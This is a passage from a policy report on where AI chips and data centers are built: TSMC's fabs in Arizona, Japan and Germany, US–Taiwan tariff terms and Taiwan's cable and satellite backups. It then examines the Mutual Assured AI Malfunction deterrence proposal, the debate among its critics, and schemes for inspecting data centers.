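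TSMC's plans mostly fit Taiwan's preference. The company made 4-nanometer chips in Arizona in 2026 while expanding 2-nanometer production in Taiwan. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* reports that a $48.5 billion plant in Taichung will mass-produce the next major generation, 1.4 nanometers (A14), from 2028. TSMC also plans to bring A14 to Arizona but has given no date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

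| Plant | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Structure complete; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Equipment due from September 2027; volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Arizona, fourth fab | Not specified | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
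| Arizona, fifth fab | Not specified | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026; no production date |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | 12 to 28 nm | Production since December 2024 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3 nm planned | Construction began in 2025 |
| Dresden, Germany | 12 to 28 nm | Construction began in 2024; production due by the end of 2027 |

The first Arizona fab has dispelled some early doubts. The City of Phoenix says its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, and Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that it is contributing to TSMC's profits. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026.

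The Dresden plant and the first Kumamoto plant will do little for AI, because they make older types of chip for cars, cameras and industrial machines. They protect European and Japanese carmakers against part of the loss of Taiwan's chips. The second Kumamoto plant will matter more for AI if TSMC carries out its plan, announced in February 2026, to make 3-nanometer chips there. Japan, unlike Taiwan, has a defense treaty with the United States, but it is also within range of Chinese missiles and might join a war over Taiwan.

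Packaging in Arizona will start later than wafer production. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant there in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029 (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*). It has also signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand packaging in the state (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Until these plants are running, the United States will remain exposed to a loss of packaging in Taiwan.

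Even with this construction, TrendForce expects Taiwan to account for about 55% of the world's advanced chip production in 2030, according to SemiMedia. A war at that point would still remove more than half of the supply, but allied governments could ration the surviving fabs' output among their armed forces and AI companies.

### The American trade terms of 2026

The United States has used tariffs to speed up the move. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), under a deal of January 15, 2026, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and the Taiwanese government would back another $250 billion. In return, the United States would cap its tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%. Focus Taiwan reports that the deal set no deadline for the investments.

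The deal also tied duty-free chip imports to American production. A company building a US fab could import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying national-security tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once it was finished. If TSMC were building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterward. Once the fab was running at capacity, Taiwan could still supply 60% of the combined total duty-free (30,000 imported wafers, alongside 20,000 made in the US). The terms give TSMC a reason to build in Arizona but do not require it to stop relying on Taiwan.

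In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion and 12 facilities. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents this as a result of the January deal, while TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, cited demand from American customers. Both probably played a part. TSMC expected to invest at most $64 billion worldwide in 2026, about a quarter of the Arizona total, so the facilities will take many years to complete.

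The tariffs kept changing. The "reciprocal" tariffs behind the January deal lost their legal basis, and the United States replaced them with a temporary 10% duty on imports from around the world, according to TechNews' *美公布 301 調查結果，台灣適用稅率 10%* (2026). In July it imposed a 10% tariff on certain Taiwanese goods. On November 25 the US Trade Representative proposed another tariff on Taiwanese goods, normally 15% but possibly as high as 25%. Hearings begin on January 25, 2027, according to 羅's *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (2026).

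The United States has largely exempted the goods its data centers need from tariffs, which suggests that it does not expect to do without Taiwan soon. The November proposal exempts servers, processors and memory chips, but not power supplies or fans sold separately. A 25% national-security tariff that took effect in January covers some advanced chips but exempts imports for American data centers. Because of that exemption, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*).

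### Cables, satellites and backups

Taiwan's internet connections are also vulnerable. Undersea cables carry nearly all of the island's international traffic and come ashore at only a few places. In December 2006 an earthquake off southern Taiwan damaged several cables at once and disrupted the internet across East Asia. Repairs took about seven weeks.

Within six days in February 2023, ships cut both internet cables between Taiwan and Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast. Taiwanese officials suspected a Chinese fishing boat and a Chinese cargo ship but had no proof of intent. About 14,000 residents shared a slow microwave radio link until a cable was working again at the end of March. The link could handle some calls and messages but not normal internet use. Taiwan has since increased the link's capacity.

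The authorities responded faster in February 2025, when a cable failed between Taiwan and Penghu, an island group in the strait. The coast guard detained the *Hong Tai 58*, a cargo ship registered in Togo with a Chinese crew. In June a court in Tainan sentenced the captain to three years in prison for deliberately damaging the cable. He had admitted carelessness but denied intent. Because the ship was close to the Taiwanese coast, jurisdiction was simpler than in Finland's *Eagle S* case, where the damage happened outside territorial waters.

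Satellites are Taiwan's main backup for a wider outage. By the end of 2024 the government had installed about 700 satellite terminals, and the telecom company Chunghwa had arranged to use the European-owned OneWeb network. Taiwan did not rely on Elon Musk's much larger Starlink, partly because Taiwanese law limited foreign ownership of telecom companies and partly because officials distrusted Musk's business ties to China.

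The terminals could keep ministries and emergency services in contact but could not replace the cables. If each of 700 terminals carried 100 megabits per second, they would carry 70 gigabits per second in total. A single modern undersea cable can carry well over a hundred times as much.

Taiwan has also considered keeping state data abroad. Since 2023 its digital ministry has worked on encrypted backups in foreign commercial clouds, split up so that no single provider can read them. This resembles Ukraine's approach more than Estonia's data embassy, partly because only about a dozen governments formally recognize Taiwan, which makes it hard to sign the kind of treaty that protects Estonia's servers in Luxembourg.

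Beijing might also claim the data in a foreign court. In 2007 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that Taiwan's government could no longer represent China in a dispute over a student dormitory in Kyoto, because Japan had recognized Beijing in 1972. The United States would be a safer host in this respect, since the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 applies American laws about foreign states to Taiwan. But storing the data there would make Taiwan depend on Washington for its data as well as its weapons. Encrypting the data and keeping copies in several countries would reduce both risks.

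### New data centers on the island

Companies are adding AI data centers in Taiwan despite the risk. In May 2025 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn and Nvidia announced a 100-megawatt AI data center there, which they planned to build in stages. Amazon opened a cloud region in Taipei the following month, with three availability zones. All three are within range of Chinese missiles, and moving them elsewhere on the main island would not put them out of range, because it is less than 400 km long.

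Local data centers give Taiwanese companies and researchers fast access to AI and let them keep sensitive data under Taiwanese law. They could also keep some services running if Taiwan's undersea cables failed. In peacetime, the supply of electricity has limited their growth more than China has. In 2024 the state power company stopped approving data centers above 5 megawatts in northern Taiwan, where power is scarce.

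A 100-megawatt data center running all year would use about 3.5% as much electricity as TSMC. That is a modest addition in normal times, but in a blockade the data center would compete with fabs and homes for the remaining fuel. The government could reasonably shut down the data center first. Its customers could move their work abroad if they had copied their data in time, but no other country has enough spare fabs to take over TSMC's production.

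## The proposal to deter rivals by keeping AI data centers open to attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China are safer if each can disable the other's most advanced AI work, so neither should try to make its data centers invulnerable. For the largest AI projects, it recommends nearly the opposite of what Estonia, Ukraine and Russia did when they tried to get important data or computers out of an enemy's reach. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

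### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It has four premises:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could soon overpower every other state, for example by inventing weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. If that state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger, including its rivals.
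3. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop such a project, whether or not they expect it to work as planned.
4. They are able to stop it, because it needs huge data centers, scarce chips and a large staff, and all of these are exposed.

If the premises are right, a government should expect its rivals to disable any AI project of its own that looks like a bid for dominance, so it has little reason to start one. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and his coauthors think MAIM already describes the world fairly well, but that governments need to work to keep it stable.

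A worried government would begin by spying to learn what its rival was building. It could then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks to be unnecessary and want governments to improve their milder options to keep it that way. They also want each government to explain these steps in advance, since a rival that knows what comes next can back down.

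MAIM deters a state by threatening to sabotage its AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence under MAD relies on retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and adds that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

A better parallel for the advice about fortifications is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses because a side with a perfect shield could have attacked without fear of retaliation. Similarly, a government whose AI project was safe from attack could finish it despite other governments' objections. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to agree not to fortify their AI projects.

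### Distance, burial and cities

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver. If that is true, China could destroy a data center in either Iowa or Taiwan, though it would need different weapons for each.

Distance still gives a data center's operators more time to respond to an attack. A Shahed drone flies at about 185 km/h, so it needs more than five hours to cover 1,000 km. A ballistic missile can cross a narrow strait in a few minutes, while one from another continent takes about half an hour. In half an hour, operators could evacuate the staff but not save the chips. They would also have just enough time to send a two-terabyte AI model to another site over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, which takes about 27 minutes, though a careful company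 would already have a copy elsewhere.

Distance also rules out cheap drones, which cannot cross an ocean. The argument for MAIM understates how much this matters. Nearly all the missiles that can cross the Pacific carry nuclear warheads, and a defender who saw one on radar could not rule out a nuclear attack. China could use shorter-range missiles, but would have to bring them close to the United States by ship or submarine. A neighboring state could attack with drones, which a defender would not mistake for the start of a nuclear war.

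Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data center deep underground to protect it from missiles would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for chips. If an ordinary site takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten. The computing capacity of the largest AI site has recently been more than tripling each year, so even a short delay would leave a company far behind. Cooling the machines and replacing old chips would also be harder underground. The finished site would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees, and rivals would have years to interfere with its construction.

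These estimates are rough, since nobody has buried an AI data center of this size. They also apply to a site meant to survive a superpower's missiles. Lighter protection may be worthwhile against a weaker attacker, which is why the UAE has considered it. But concrete that the UAE adds against Iran would also give an American-run AI campus a little protection against China, and China may not care that it was meant for Iran.

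Hendrycks and colleagues also advise building large AI data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Companies would then lose some benefits of being close to cities, such as the ability to heat homes, as Microsoft's data centers around Helsinki can. Remote sites also make an attack politically easier. This partly helps MAIM, because a threat to bomb a remote site is more believable than a threat to bomb a suburb, but it is a disadvantage if the attacker has misread the evidence.

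The proposal poses a problem for countries that host another power's AI. China might expect a milder response to an attack on an American-run data center in a third country than to an attack on one in Texas. The host could then suffer the first strike in a dispute over a project it did not control, which would be a severe form of entrapment.

### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM requires each government to recognize a dangerous project before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can, because spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed comparatively little computing power. Governments might also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous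 one. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might take it for a rush toward superintelligence.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 5 of a rival's 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies recognize 90% of the real bids but wrongly flag 10% of the harmless projects. On average they will flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their alarms will be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, but if it waited for certainty, it could act too late to stop a real bid.

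It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that everyone recognizes a nuclear strike, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks has proposed a specific trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this trigger comes too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that AI will take over research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when the trigger is met, and that the final stage could be too quick for a rival to notice and respond. He also considers the plan circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government needs the information from inspections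 to know when to threaten.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If a rival misunderstood, it would learn from mild sabotage that it had gone too far. Finally, they argue that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

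The proposal's supporters are right that the fear would exist anyway, but a doctrine of early attack makes each misjudgment more dangerous. The comparison with the power grid is also weak, because everyone notices a blackout, but an AI system could cross the line on servers that no outsider can see.

Abecassis would therefore move the trigger much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the buildup of large numbers of them in data centers. Other governments could monitor both more easily. The limit would have major drawbacks, because it would also hold back useful AI, and many of the data centers now under construction might violate it.

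### Whether an attack would stop the project

Wildeford and Delaney think a determined government could survive an attack by rebuilding the data center, moving the work elsewhere, or spreading and hiding its computers beforehand. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either power could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

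An incomplete attack delays a project. Suppose a company has divided a project equally among ten sites and an attack disables eight. If the other two can carry on alone, work that would have taken one month now takes five. Abecassis has seen a similar result in exercises where players represent the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which both continued more slowly.

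A delay may be too weak a deterrent when success is worth so much. If a government values success at 100 times the cost of the project, then by a simple calculation it should go ahead unless its rivals can stop more than 99 attempts in 100. Abecassis accepts that real leaders dislike gambles and might give up well before that point. But they might also take greater risks if they feared that a rival would succeed first.

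Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't completely stop a project. A government that hides or fortifies its data centers has less money for research, so the threat of attack slows the project even if no attack comes. If the government fortifies them despite repeated warnings, its rivals learn something about its intentions. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data center under construction. Such a project would be a much clearer trigger than an advance in software. Russia might then have to explain the purpose of its planned data centers in mines, even if they stored only ordinary government data such as tax records.

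In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon questions whether superintelligence would bring dominance. He argues that a nuclear power could still protect its weapons by hiding submarines, moving launchers, using decoys and keeping control systems off networks, and that its enemy could never fully test a plan to destroy all those weapons at once. A country that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to start a war over a data center.

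Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of dominance could still lead to an attack. But Mueller thinks China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy it. In that case China would want to spy on American data centers and have good reason to leave them running.

### Escalation and the case for protection

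Wildeford and Delaney's most serious worry is escalation. They cite a 2018 American policy document that allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they would have no reason to take China's threat to attack data centers seriously.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) The guards, background checks and strong cybersecurity that protect AI models from theft would also prevent a rival from interfering in ways milder than a missile strike.

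Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backward. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on being ready to strike first. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and wants data centers dispersed, hidden, hardened and defended to make attacks harder. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience over limits on AI progress.

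The two approaches give nearly opposite advice on where and how to build:

| Question | To keep projects open to attack | To make projects hard to attack |
|---|---|---|
| How many sites? | A few large ones | Many, with spare capacity |
| How visible? | Known to rivals and open to inspection | Hidden where possible |
| How well protected? | No defenses that a major power could not overcome | Hardened buildings and active defenses |

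The choice depends mainly on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to develop gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. If that is right, rivals have little reason to attack, and the United States can protect its data centers without alarming them much. If a sudden leap is possible, a hidden and fortified AI project is what a rival would fear most. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says mutual threats of sabotage could be the default whether or not governments choose them as a policy. It describes the stability of such an arrangement as very uncertain, and says each side would need to be able to see and disrupt the other's projects.

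### What the strikes of 2026 do and do not show

The attacks on data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia confirmed that governments will bomb commercial data centers and that cheap drones can disable them. They are much weaker evidence about MAIM, because none of the attackers was known to be trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. Dennis Murphy suggests in *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* that the sites in the UAE may have been chosen because they were easy targets, being large and fragile with no air defenses of their own. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did military work. Iran could send a message without knowing this, but a government trying to stop a particular AI project would need much better information.

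The attackers were also already at war. Nobody in 2026 took what would be the hardest step in MAIM, an attack by one nuclear power on another in peacetime. Ukraine struck data centers in Russia, which has nuclear weapons, without provoking a nuclear response, but by then the war was in its fifth year and Ukraine had hit many other important targets. Being exposed to each other's attacks did not make either country hold back.

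The strikes on Yandex interrupted its AI training but apparently did not end it, since the company says its supercomputers survived. This fits the critics' view that a physical attack would probably only delay a project, although a determined rival could attack repeatedly.

Cases in which states attacked or considered attacking nuclear programs are closer precedents, but not very encouraging ones. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret weapons program. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons, which gives American leaders far more reason for caution.

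AI data centers are more likely to come under attack in a war that starts for some other reason. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, where either the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects the largest data center campuses to become high-value targets and thinks new hubs could change defense planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. Protecting data centers would be useful in such a war, whatever effect it had on deterrence beforehand.

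### Inspections and military bases

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to inspect each other's data centers so that they don't have to rely on spies and don't attack sites that only serve ordinary customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this might work. Inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This requires little new technology, but the host government has to let the inspectors in.

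Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One option is to put them in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors would not need to see the company's software.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. A government could break an agreement by linking many small sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. A site that size would need only about 7 megawatts and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary industry in satellite images.

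A related proposal is to keep AI data centers and military facilities on separate sites. Few governments would let a rival's officials enter an air base to count chips, and a rival refused entry might assume the most threatening explanation. If the data center has its own site, inspectors can visit it without seeing aircraft, weapons or command posts.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that checking compliance with an agreement could expose both military and commercial secrets. They want leading governments and companies to adopt standards that make military AI recognizable, such as using distinct hardware. Separate buildings would serve a similar purpose.

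Governments have reasons to put data centers on military bases, which have guards and spare land. In 2025 the US Air Force offered developers sites on five of its bases. A government that wants inspections later would do better to reject such projects or limit them to military computing.

Even if military and civilian data centers were on separate sites, armies might still use the civilian ones. Just Security describes reports that an Israeli intelligence unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone conversations in Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off the unit's access in 2025. Inspectors who counted the chips in that building would have found nothing unusual. To detect such use, they would need access to customer records or to the data and programs on the machines, which companies and armies would be much less willing to allow than a chip count.

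The distance needed between a data center and a military base depends on the purpose of the separation. A separate fence and entrance might be enough for inspectors. Protecting the data center from missiles that miss the base requires much more space, which is a problem for the campus near Al Dhafra Air Base in Abu Dhabi.
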